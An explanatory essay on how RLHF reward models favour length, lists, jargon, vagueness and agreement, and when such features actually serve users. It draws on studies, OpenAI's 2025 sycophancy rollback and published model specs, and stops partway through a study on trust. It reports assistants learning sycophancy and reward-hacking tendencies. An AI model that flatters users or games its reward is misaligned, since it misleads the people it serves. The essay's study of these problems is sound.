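# When Longer, Hedged or Agreeable AI Responses Serve the User

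## What reward models favour in an assistant's answers

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text one piece at a time. Its developers have trained it further to answer requests in ways people like. Much of this training relies on a second program, the reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number. Developers adjust the assistant until its answers receive high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

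Assistants trained this way often write at length, use lists, keep to generalities and agree with the user. Sometimes these habits help, since a beginner may want a long explanation and a user who gets agreement may be right. In other cases they only raise the answer's score. A favoured feature is any property of an answer that raises its score. A reward artefact is a favoured feature that does nothing for the user and is present only because training rewarded it. A warranted feature improves something the user cares about by enough to justify the time and attention it takes. Telling artefacts from warranted features requires first knowing which features raise the score, and researchers have had some trouble measuring this.

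### From choices between answers to a score

Training a reward model begins with comparisons. A rater reads a request and two answers to it and picks the better answer, and developers gather these choices, often by the tens of thousands. The reward model is usually a language model itself, altered so that it outputs a score. Training fits the scores to the choices by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

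P(rater picks A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B. The chance that a rater picks A depends only on how far A's score is above B's. Equal scores give A an even chance, a one-point lead gives it about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

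Preference data records which answer a rater chose, but not why. If a rater picks an answer because it is correct, and that answer is also longer, the choice fits both "correct answers score higher" and "longer answers score higher", and length is much easier to detect than correctness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the reward model as a lossy compression. It reduces truthfulness, tone, safety and much else to one number, and the traits that survive tend to be the ones that are easy to measure.

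During training, the assistant answers practice requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers subtract a penalty that grows as the assistant's output drifts from the original model's, which helps to keep out strange text that happens to score well. Even a slight bias in the scores matters, because training reinforces whatever raises them. Wang and colleagues explain that strong training pushes the assistant towards kinds of answer that the raters' comparisons hardly covered, where the score is least reliable. Some developers replace the human raters with a language model. This is easier to scale up, but the assistant then learns from one model's approximation of what people like.

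### Why a correlation with length proves little

Researchers suspected early on that reward models favour length, because assistants' answers grew longer during RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained assistants on three sets of comparisons to see what raised the score. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers that human raters had compared, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The researchers then measured how much the score rose among answers of similar length. These gains made up only 2% of the total on WebGPT, but about half on technical questions from the Stack Exchange websites. They also trained assistants without the reward model, rewarding answers only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, a panel of language-model judges preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the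 time, compared with 58% for answers from the assistant trained with the reward model.

The reward model may have learned more than to count words. Singhal and colleagues noted that longer answers may be more informative, though their judges might also favour length. One of their results supports the first point. When they picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the judges saw no improvement on WebGPT (48%), even though these answers were longer than those from the length-only training. That training had evidently changed something besides length, and the researchers suspected that it had made the answers more descriptive.

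Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, separated length from content more directly, using OpenAI's GPT-4 as the judge. When they tripled an answer's length by pasting it three times, without adding information, it lost to the original more often than it won. Answers that GPT-4 had filled with broad, unrelated detail also lost. However, answers that covered the question thoroughly beat ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones. These results suggest that length sways such a judge mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information. The study's measure of information, conditional entropy, reflects how much content an answer contains but not whether the reader has any use for it.

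Human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,000 of raters' choices between two answers, taken from a public dataset of Anthropic, the developer of Claude. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and the researchers estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices with the others held fixed. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, no single feature raised or lowered the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also counted in an answer's favour.

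The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 popular misconceptions. A persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception outscored a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. The endorsing answer usually lost to a correction that included an explanation, although it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The missing explanation therefore accounts for much of the 95% figure, and not all of it reflects a preference for sycophancy, meaning agreement or praise that an assistant gives to please, whatever the merits. When Sharma and colleagues used this reward model to select answers and train an assistant, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

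Statistical controls of this kind only cover the features that somebody thought to label. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of a test set in which negative film reviews also contain more typos. Anyone who compares the average scores of positive and negative reviews will attribute the effect of the typos to sentiment, and may find a large effect even if sentiment doesn't affect the reward model's scores. One remedy is to have a language model rewrite an answer so that a single feature changes, then compare the two scores, but rewriting models also make other corrections. GPT-4o, for instance, corrected typos almost every time, whatever the instruction.

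Reber and colleagues solved this by rewriting each answer twice. To test length, one would have the model lengthen an answer, then shorten the long version, and compare only the two rewrites. The model fixes typos in both, so unwanted changes like these cancel out on average. The mathematical guarantee requires that the stray edits not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their effect on the score simply add to that of the feature under test. Length may not meet the first condition, because the model may add facts when lengthening an answer and drop some when shortening it.

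The two approaches can give opposite results for the same reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led a standard leaderboard at the time. Across the varied answers in that leaderboard's benchmark, its scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27). The researchers also lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480 without changing the result. The same model ranked wrong answers above the longer versions more often than above the short ones.

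### What the controlled pairs found

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of several features at once. It applies the double rewrite to length, structure (the use of lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, it uses 100 controlled pairs of rewrites, each pair being two versions of one answer that differ mainly in that feature. GPT-4o did the rewriting. For length, it was told to make the answer longer and change nothing else. For vagueness, it was told to touch on many aspects of the topic without going into any of them, and for sycophancy, to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without overdoing it.

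Four openly available reward models scored both versions of every pair. Three commercial language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the versions directly. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority counted as the human verdict. The human judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, except in the vagueness test. Its questions concerned research on language processing, and the authors judged those pairs themselves.

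The reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and the wordier version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, model preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the strength of each feature with the preferences of models and people, on a scale where zero means no relation and one a perfect match. The average was +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people, which suggests that people, if anything, slightly disliked the features that raised the model's score.

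These averages combine very different results. The reward models' strongest preference was for lists, and people shared it, choosing lists about as often and disagreeing with the models in only about 15% of pairs. People chose the wordier version just 33.7% of the time, while the reward models chose it 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% for people and 47.5% for the reward models, so the models were nearly indifferent to jargon that people clearly disliked. The reward models chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs. For both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people more than half the time.

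The results for sycophancy are harder to interpret. Reward models picked the agreeable version about as often as people did, or slightly less, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the models' tendency as mirroring the human one. But the models and people made different choices in 40.6% of individual pairs. People chose the agreeable version about half the time, so random picks would have differed from theirs in about 50% of pairs. The reward models were therefore only somewhat better than chance at predicting when people would prefer the agreeable version. The language-model judges did worse, picking the agreeable version in about 75% to 85% of cases.

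Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions with known answers. For each model, they kept only the questions it ranked correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added a wrong suggestion. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers tried to remove this tendency by deleting the direction in a model's internal activations that corresponds to agreement, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing some other loss.

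The training data partly explains these biases. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the collection behind all four reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of the two answers was structured, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, much higher than the 20.9% in the controlled pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that jargon in ordinary data appears alongside other qualities, whereas the rewrites in the controlled pairs isolate it and make it conspicuous. Because technical words often accompany expertise, a reward model trained on ordinary data may learn to reward the words themselves.

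Further training on examples that marked the altered version as worse lowered the average conflict from 39.4% to 32.5%, with most of the improvement on vagueness and jargon. Conflict over sycophancy rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, well within the margin of error. The reward models had not favoured agreement too strongly before this training, so training them to mark it down in general did not help.

The human verdicts in the study are noisier than the percentages suggest. After dropping ties and fully split votes, the researchers had 89 pairs left for length, with an agreement score of 71.9%. They counted a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so this score implies that all three raters agreed on only about one length pair in six. Raters tended to prefer the less wordy versions, but they often disagreed with each other, and this must explain some of their conflict with the models.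 For vagueness, the same calculation implies that the researchers' own votes were unanimous on more than half the pairs. The study is also narrow, since the reward models were all trained on one data collection and every exchange was a single question in English. In the appendix, the prompt for removing structure is word for word the same as the prompt for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about how the structure pairs were made.

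The more important limit is that the pairs don't include answers whose content needs the extra length. GPT-4o wrote the long versions, and a model told to add words and change nothing else will mostly add padding, so it is no surprise that people usually preferred the shorter text. The result shows that reward models often reward padding, but it cannot show whether length is useful when the content requires it. The jargon comparison has a related problem, because the prompt asked for wording to suit "a technically proficient audience" but general participants judged the result, and specialists might have judged it differently.

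### Vague answers and explicit doubt

Vagueness is different from hedging, so the preference for vague answers doesn't by itself support the common criticism that this kind of training teaches assistants to hedge. A hedge weakens a claim or states a doubt about it, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott". The vague versions in the rewrite pairs made many broad claims without developing any of them, and the instructions didn't ask for any admission of doubt. Researchers who tested explicit statements of doubt found that they lowered the score.

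Early evidence comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They gave a reward model from the OpenAssistant project questions about capital cities, paired with various ways of opening a reply. Plain statements, which did not mention confidence, averaged a score of 4.03, expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's") 0.82, and expressions of doubt −1.86. The low score for certainty means that the model did not simply reward confidence.

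Human raters showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In the datasets behind that reward model, Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 5.02% of the answers that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected answers. The researchers concluded that raters were biased against doubt but not towards certainty. They also compared models from before and after RLHF, and found that models expressed doubt more often than certainty before it and certainty more often than doubt afterwards.

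A small difference in the data had thus become a large one in the scores. But Zhou and colleagues tested only one reward model, on a narrow set of questions, and reward models have improved a great deal since. Fein and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant model and four much newer ones on questions from general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They said a good reward model should score a plain correct answer at least as high as a hedged correct one, and a hedged correct answer at least as high as any wrong one. Among wrong answers, it should score the hedged version higher, since the hedge at least warns the reader.

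None of the five newer models met this standard. They all scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the researchers added the phrase to the correct answer and left the wrong one plain, the reward models' accuracy at picking the correct answer fell by 22.6% on average. So in 2026, explicit doubt still lowers an answer's score, and can lead a reward model to rank a wrong answer above a correct one.

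In a second test, the researchers attached low, medium or high stated confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models gave high confidence their best score mainly when they had the answer right. This measures discrimination, the degree to which doubt accompanies wrong answers rather than right ones. The best of the five models reached a correlation of 0.35, and the OpenAssistant model had a correlation of zero.

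A simple correction worked on the penalty for expressing doubt, though not on agreement. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each model's activations that separates hedged from plain wording. Where a reward model had ranked the answers correctly, it still scored the plain version higher, but where it had ranked them wrongly, it now scored the hedged version higher. The models therefore already contained at least some information about when doubt was appropriate, but a general penalty for expressing doubt had masked it.

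## Pleasing a user and serving a user

A reward model learns from people's reactions to answers they have just read. Those reactions show what pleased someone, but a user may want more from an answer than to be pleased by it. Suppose a man asks an assistant to comment on his job application letter. The assistant praises it and suggests two small changes, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up. His rating measures approval, meaning how highly a person rates an answer right after reading it.

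A week later, a recruiter tells him that she stops reading letters like his at the second paragraph, and he wishes the assistant had warned him. His second verdict comes closer to reflective endorsement, which is what a user would think of an answer if they knew the relevant facts and had time to consider them. The outcome is what happens to him afterwards, such as whether he gets interviews and writes a better letter next time.

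Each of these standards has a weakness. Approval is easy to collect, but readers can't take into account what they don't know. Reflective endorsement is usually hypothetical, so someone has to estimate it. Outcomes depend partly on luck, since an applicant with a good letter can lose to a stronger candidate, so judging a kind of answer by its outcomes requires many similar cases.

Outcomes and the user's considered view work better together as standards. Outcomes show what an answer did, and the considered view determines which effects matter and how much reading time they are worth. Approval is evidence about both, but its quality varies. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, consider approval a good guide where people can judge success immediately, as with working code, but a poor guide to advice on relationships, hard decisions and long-term goals.

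### Warranted features and spurious ones

Whether a feature is warranted depends on how much it improves the outcome for this user and this request, compared with the same answer without it. A reward artefact may raise approval, but it does not improve the outcome. The term also implies that the feature is there only because training rewarded it, which nobody can tell from a single reply. A useless closing paragraph might come from the reward model or from the web pages used in the assistant's initial training, so one can show that a feature is useless without knowing whether it is an artefact.

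Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, define a related idea, the spurious feature. Let x be the request, y the answer and R(x, y) the answer's true value, and let φ_1 to φ_K be measurable features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. Feature φ_i is spurious if

E[ R(x, y) | x, φ_j(x, y) for all j ≠ i ] does not depend on φ_i(x, y)

A feature is spurious if answers with more of it have the same average true value as answers with less of it, when the request and the answers' other features are held fixed.

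The condition applies to a distribution of requests and answers that the researcher chooses, so whether a feature is spurious depends on that choice. For example, an explanation of why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain adds nothing for cooks who only want the temperature, but it may be the most valuable part of an answer to a physics student. The explanation is spurious in a collection of requests from these cooks, but it becomes relevant if the collection also includes requests recognisably from students, because the value of some answers then depends on it.

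A cook and a student may also type the same question. The definition then averages over the two, so if the explanation helps the student as much as it delays the cook, it counts as spurious even though it matters to both. The definition of a warranted feature therefore refers to a particular user as well as a particular request.

Whether length counts as spurious also depends on which other features the researcher lists. If the list includes the amount of information, extra length with that amount held fixed is only surplus words, so length will often be spurious. Otherwise, the researcher will attribute the information's value to length. Lamparth and colleagues regard length as partly informative. It contributes to value directly, through comprehensiveness, and is linked to hedging and sycophancy, so their definition will generally class it as relevant. In their experiment, penalizing length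 also made an assistant overconfident. The definition requires that each feature can vary while the others stay the same, which isn't always possible. For example, a five-word answer has little room for exclamation marks.

A feature can be relevant without being warranted. Padding that wastes a reader's time is formally relevant because it lowers the value of the answer. The definition of relevance also takes the true value R as given. If R is approval, flattery that users enjoy is relevant, but if R is the outcome, the same flattery may be spurious or harmful. The definition of a warranted feature uses the outcome, weighed as the user would weigh it on reflection.

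### The case for trusting a favoured feature

A developer might still argue that favoured features deserve some trust, since they come from human choices. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Raters prefer answers that have the feature.
2. Raters judge answers as users would.
3. Answers that please on reading also serve the user later.
4. The reward model has learned the reason for the raters' preference, and not a surface sign that accompanies it.

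If all four are true, a higher score is good evidence that a feature is warranted. But any one can be false even when the other three are true.

Sometimes raters don't prefer the feature at all. In the controlled pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, wordiness failed this test and lists passed it.

Raters can also differ from users because they read somebody else's request, don't have the problem behind it and won't act on the answer. Even expert raters can disagree with each other. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists used the same rubric to rate identical answers about mental healthcare. Their agreement was between 0.09 and 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In interviews, researchers traced consistent differences between the psychiatrists to incompatible clinical frameworks, so the differences were not just careless errors that would average out with more ratings.

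The source of the ratings also matters. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis that tested the rule "prefer neutrality over information" on two collections of human preferences, PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Where the rule applied, it matched 58.0% of choices in PRISM but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. Guessing would match about half, so the two groups leaned in opposite directions. A reward model trained on one collection could give high scores to neutral answers that the people behind the other would mark down.

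Even when raters and users agree, an answer that pleases now may not help later. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who repeatedly asks for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable each time. But over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and a rater who sees only one exchange has no reason to rate any of them lower.

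In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, then withdrew it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company tests promising updates on a small number of users and tracks their thumbs up and down, their choices between side-by-side answers and their patterns of use. These measures show whether people like a model and return to it, but not whether its advice served them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the sycophancy.

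Finally, the reward model may learn the wrong rule even when raters choose well, for instance by rewarding length when raters were choosing completeness. More comparisons of the same kind won't show which rule it learned, because many scoring rules fit the same choices. Lamparth and colleagues point out that two reward models can rank every pair of answers identically and still train different assistants, because training depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Even if the rankings are correct, an exaggerated gap can turn a mild and reasonable preference for detail into a habit of writing too much.

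If the premise is false, the score is no reason to trust the feature, so evidence that it helps must come from somewhere else. The feature may still be useful.

### Four difficult cases

Padding means words that could be removed without loss to the particular reader, so the same words can be padding for one user and not for another. Suppose a woman has mistyped an account number and asks whether her money is lost. The assistant correctly answers that her bank will return it within a few days, then repeats this in different words for two more paragraphs. If the repetition lets her sleep, some of it is not padding for her, although it would be for an accountant with the same question. The repetition is warranted if one kind sentence would not have calmed her equally well and if the calm lasts. If she returns every hour to ask again, further reassurance may be feeding her worry and is no longer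 warranted, even if she rates every reply highly.

A user may also dislike a correct reply. A student asks an assistant to confirm his proof is right, and it points out an error in the third line. He is annoyed and gives the reply a thumbs-down. If he then fixes the proof, the correction was warranted despite his rating. But if the reply is so curt that he stops reading and submits the proof unchanged, it hasn't helped him, and gentler wording might have. He may also have a good reason to dislike the reply, for instance if he had already found the error and was asking about a later step.

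Serving users doesn't generally require telling them things they don't want to hear. Suppose a man writes that his dog died this morning and that he wants comfort, not advice. Five steps for coping with grief may be accurate, but he has said he doesn't want them. He wants to feel less alone for the moment, and he can judge better than anyone else whether a response helps with that, so his approval is good evidence that it served him. The assistant can also comfort him without agreeing with anything false. If he blames himself for the death, it can treat his guilt as understandable without judging whether he was at fault.

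In the last case, a user asks for a one-line command to empty a folder, with no explanation, but the command deletes files permanently. A one-sentence warning breaks her instruction and may irritate her. Whether it is warranted depends on how likely she is to be unaware of the danger and how much she could lose. Suppose the warning would keep one in a hundred such users from losing eight hours of work. It then saves an average of almost five minutes per user and takes about five seconds to read. If it would help only one in a hundred thousand, the average saving is about 0.3 seconds, which is less than the reading time. The assistant therefore has to judge what the user probably knows, and it should give only the command if she has said that she has a backup.

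### The objection from paternalism

All of this could be called paternalistic. A user who presses thumbs-up has expressed a preference, and it seems presumptuous for a developer to say she would want something else if she thought harder. The developer may misjudge her, and it has its own values and commercial interests.

Reflective endorsement answers part of this charge because it is based on the user's own aims. The man with the application letter wanted interviews before he consulted the assistant, and frank criticism would have served that aim. An assistant that lectured him about choosing a worthier career would be replacing his aim with another. One practical check is whether the assistant could openly tell the user what it was doing and why. A warning about deleted files passes this check because the user can see it and ignore it, while leaving out a relevant fact to steer her would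 fail.

Training on approval also makes a choice for the user, because it puts her immediate reaction ahead of her later judgement. But what she would endorse on reflection has to be imagined, and whoever imagines it can easily give her their own opinions. Asking real users some days later is better, but the answer itself may have shaped what they think by then. Someone flattered into a bad decision may go on defending it. What users endorse later therefore has to be compared with what happened to them.

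Anderson and colleagues propose leaving more of the choice to users. They argue that providers should offer at least one optional, widely accessible mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's stated goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or change the mode. Approval would remain a reasonable target for work such as coding and summarising.

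Developers of such a mode would need evidence about outcomes. Anderson and colleagues suggest gathering it through voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. It would be easier to score single replies for signs that psychologists associate with well-being, such as support without endorsement, but researchers would first have to check that these signs predict real benefits.

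The proposal is easier to defend against the charge of paternalism than some of the comparisons behind it. Anderson and colleagues liken a good adviser to a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy, but an adult user has not given an assistant that authority. Their comparison with a therapist or mentor fits better, because people usually choose those relationships. They concede that defaults and labels can steer people even when a mode is optional. Users who most want constant reassurance may also be the least likely to choose a coach. *Position* is a position paper and does not test whether the mode improves anyone's life.

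### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published rules already cover more than winning users' approval. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mainly of direct instructions to the company's models, with a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI commits to optimising for user benefit rather than for revenue or for time on the site that does not benefit the user. It also explains why its models should not choose which instructions to follow based on OpenAI's view of the social good, which limits paternalism.

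The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from 2024, made thorough but efficient responses the default, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules of the February 2025 version with their levels of authority. "Don't be sycophantic" is a user-level rule, and "Express uncertainty" is a guideline, the lowest level. OpenAI says most of its rules are defaults that users and developers can override, so a user who finds stated doubts unhelpful can generally ask for fewer. *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) notes that the 2025 version also allowed a model to push back politely when a request ran counter to the user's best interests.

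OpenAI has since added rules that relate more directly to later outcomes. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), under the October 2025 revision, models should acknowledge a distressed user's feelings without reinforcing inaccurate or potentially harmful ideas. The revision also discouraged language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

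Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude comes closest to the standard of reflective endorsement. It asks Claude to give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and treats reliance on Claude as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The constitution warns against flattery, but also against moralising and needless caveats, and asks Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has.

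These documents state what the developers intend, but a model may behave differently. OpenAI has also changed its models in response to complaints about style. It says that a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced unnecessary caveats and reflected user feedback, and that a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses. Such feedback can show that caveats annoyed people, but not whether some of them were warnings that a user needed.

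## When a longer explanation helps a novice

The controlled rewrite pairs did not establish when a longer answer is worth reading. A longer answer can help someone new to a subject by defining a term, supplying a step that experts skip, working through an example or warning of a common mistake. Repeating a point the reader has already understood doesn't help, and unrequested background gives a novice more to sort through. Lists suit separate items, such as things to pack for a trip, but work less well for explanations. Splitting an argument into bullet points tends to remove the "because" and "so" that connect its steps, and novices can't easily put them back.

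### One question for two readers

Suppose a user asks why a bond's price falls when interest rates rise. Here is an answer for someone who has never bought a bond, with the purpose of each sentence beside it.

| Sentence | What it does for a novice |
|---|---|
| The price falls because new bonds now pay more interest, so buyers will only take an old one at a discount. | Answers the question |
| A bond is a loan that you can sell to someone else, usually with payments that stay the same whatever happens to interest rates. | Defines the term and gives the fact on which the rest depends |
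| Say you paid $1,000 for a bond that will pay you $1,030 in a year. | Starts an example |
| Rates then rise, and $1,000 now buys a new bond that will pay $1,050. | Shows what has changed |
| A buyer who can earn 5% elsewhere will pay you only about $981, because $981 plus 5% comes to $1,030. | Supplies the step that experts skip, from a higher rate to a lower price |
| If you keep the bond for the year and the borrower pays, you will still get your $1,030. | Warns against thinking that the promised payment has shrunk |

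An investment analyst with the same question needs much less: "The cash flows are fixed, so a higher discount rate lowers their present value. For a small rise in yield, the percentage fall in price is roughly that rise times the modified duration." The first sentence replaces nearly all of the table, because an analyst already knows that "present value" means the calculation in its fifth row. The second goes beyond the question, but it lets the analyst estimate the fall for any ordinary bond. Modified duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. For the bond in the table it is about 0.97, so a rise of two percentage points lowers the price by about 1.9%, or $19. The second sentence would only give a novice two undefined terms, "yield" and "modified duration".

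Some additions would help neither reader. Medieval Venice paid for wars with loans its citizens could sell to one another, which is interesting but doesn't explain the price. A list of the kinds of bonds wouldn't explain it either, and a closing summary would repeat the first sentence.

Even a useful addition can be wrong for a particular novice. The last sentence in the table is true for someone who owns an individual bond, but many beginners own shares in a bond fund. A typical fund keeps buying and selling bonds and has no set date for repaying the investor, so the warning could give these beginners a new misunderstanding.

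### What experiments on learning found

Research on human learning helps explain why such additions work. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, about four according to a 2001 review by the psychologist Nelson Cowan. What counts as one item depends on what the person already knows. "Present value" is a single idea for the analyst, while a novice has to keep track of a future payment, an interest rate and the calculation that links them. A definition adds words but can leave the novice with less to hold in mind, if it comes before the reasoning that uses the term. Five definitions in a row would strain the same capacity.

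Worked examples help for a related reason. Learners who don't yet know a method spend most of their attention searching for the next step, which leaves little for noticing how the method works. In experiments published in 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested worked examples with students learning to rearrange algebraic equations. Some students studied solved equations alongside similar ones to solve themselves, and others only solved equations. Those who had studied solutions later solved problems of the same kind faster and with fewer errors, but had no such advantage on problems with a different structure. The example in the table should likewise help a novice price another one-year bond, but perhaps not a ten-year bond that pays interest every six months.

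Interesting but irrelevant details can make an explanation harder to learn from. In four experiments published in 1998, Shannon Harp and Richard Mayer had students read about how lightning forms. Students whose text also contained vivid, irrelevant facts remembered fewer of the main ideas and came up with fewer solutions when they had to apply them. The details did the most damage at the start of the text and less at the end. Harp and Mayer concluded that the details led readers to organise what followed around the wrong topic. If an assistant has to include such a detail, it should put it at the end.

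Guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. Slava Kalyuga and three co-authors demonstrated it in 2001 with trade apprentices, who at first learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. After more training, the reverse was true. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod covered 60 studies, 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, according to *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers. One explanation for the effect is that experts spend effort comparing the guidance with what they already know. Learning and the Brain adds a motivational explanation, which is that support makes a novice feel more competent but may reduce an expert's sense of autonomy.

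None of the experiments described here compared a long answer from an assistant with a short one. Sweller and Cooper compared studying solutions with solving problems, and their students were there to learn and faced a test afterwards. A user deciding whether to sell a bond before Friday may not want to learn how to price it. The experiments therefore support particular kinds of content for people who want to understand a subject, but are only indirect evidence about length.

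### Whether novices need long answers

Some researchers think that novices need less text than experts. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) hold that novices need short answers that explain basic concepts in plain language, while experts want dense answers that begin with the conclusion and leave out the basics. They infer this from the Dreyfus model, a 1980 account of how people acquire skills in five stages. In this model, novices depend on explicit facts and rules, and complex information easily overwhelms them. Cao and Huang did not test whether novices learn more from short answers.

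Their two requirements for novices can conflict, because explaining basic concepts takes words. The novice's answer about bonds is more than three times as long as the analyst's, although it contains little jargon. Limiting the number of new ideas instead of the number of words mostly resolves the conflict. An assistant can leave out tax, credit ratings and anything else the question doesn't involve, then explain the two or three remaining ideas as fully as the reader needs. The result may still be short, but it will often be longer than the version for an expert.

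Another approach is to reorganise the explanation. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) instructed a model to give novices simple, concrete explanations of the essential ideas. The instructions recommended step-by-step guidance and help telling concepts apart for beginners, who know a few key terms, and information-dense answers for experts. Forty students used the system to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business, and reported how familiar they were with the subject of each question. For each of 1,270 questions, they rated their satisfaction with an ordinary answer and an adapted one, without knowing which was which. The ratings averaged 3.71 out of 5 for the ordinary answers and 4.36 for the adapted ones.

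Sixteen of the students returned for a second test with a newer model. When answers matched their reported level, novices' average rating rose from 3.60 to 4.08. Experts' average rose from 3.52 to 4.28, but they had asked only 25 of the 522 questions. Ratings at the intermediate level barely changed (3.66 and 3.67), perhaps because an ordinary answer already suits those students.

These ratings measure approval. The students in the main study took a quiz at the end, but they had all read both kinds of answer, so their scores could not show which kind taught them more. The researchers used the same generation settings for both kinds, but that doesn't make the answers equally long, so the effect of length is also unknown.

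Conversations from ordinary use suggest that novices don't object to advanced answers. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4-Turbo to label expertise in 25,033 English conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. The model classed 64% of users as novices, but rated the assistant as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. The replies seemed to suit someone more expert than the user in 57% of conversations, and someone less expert in only 4%.

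Estimated satisfaction was generally higher when the assistant replied at a proficient or expert level, whatever the user's own level. It fell when users knew more than the assistant's replies showed, and became negative once the gap reached one level on the five-level scale. The gap was more strongly correlated with lower satisfaction on complex tasks (−0.29) than on simple ones (−0.04). Users wrote more when the assistant's level was close to their own. Palta and colleagues treat this as a sign of engagement, though people may also write more because they are confused.

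This is weak evidence that expert answers serve novices. Language models estimated both expertise and satisfaction from the same conversations, so a poor reply could have lowered both estimates. Palta and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are predictions and their results correlational. The satisfaction score also estimates approval, and novices may well approve of an expert-sounding answer they only half understood. The study does not establish whether longer answers help novices, since an expert answer can be brief.

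### How length affects a reader's confidence

Length can also change how much people trust an answer, regardless of what they learn from it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school to professional level. For each of 40 questions, participants estimated the probability that the model's answer was right. Most had no special knowledge of the multiple-choice subjects, so they had to rely largely on the explanation.

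In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' usual explanations. They tended to overestimate the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was measured as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Participants averaged about 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey.

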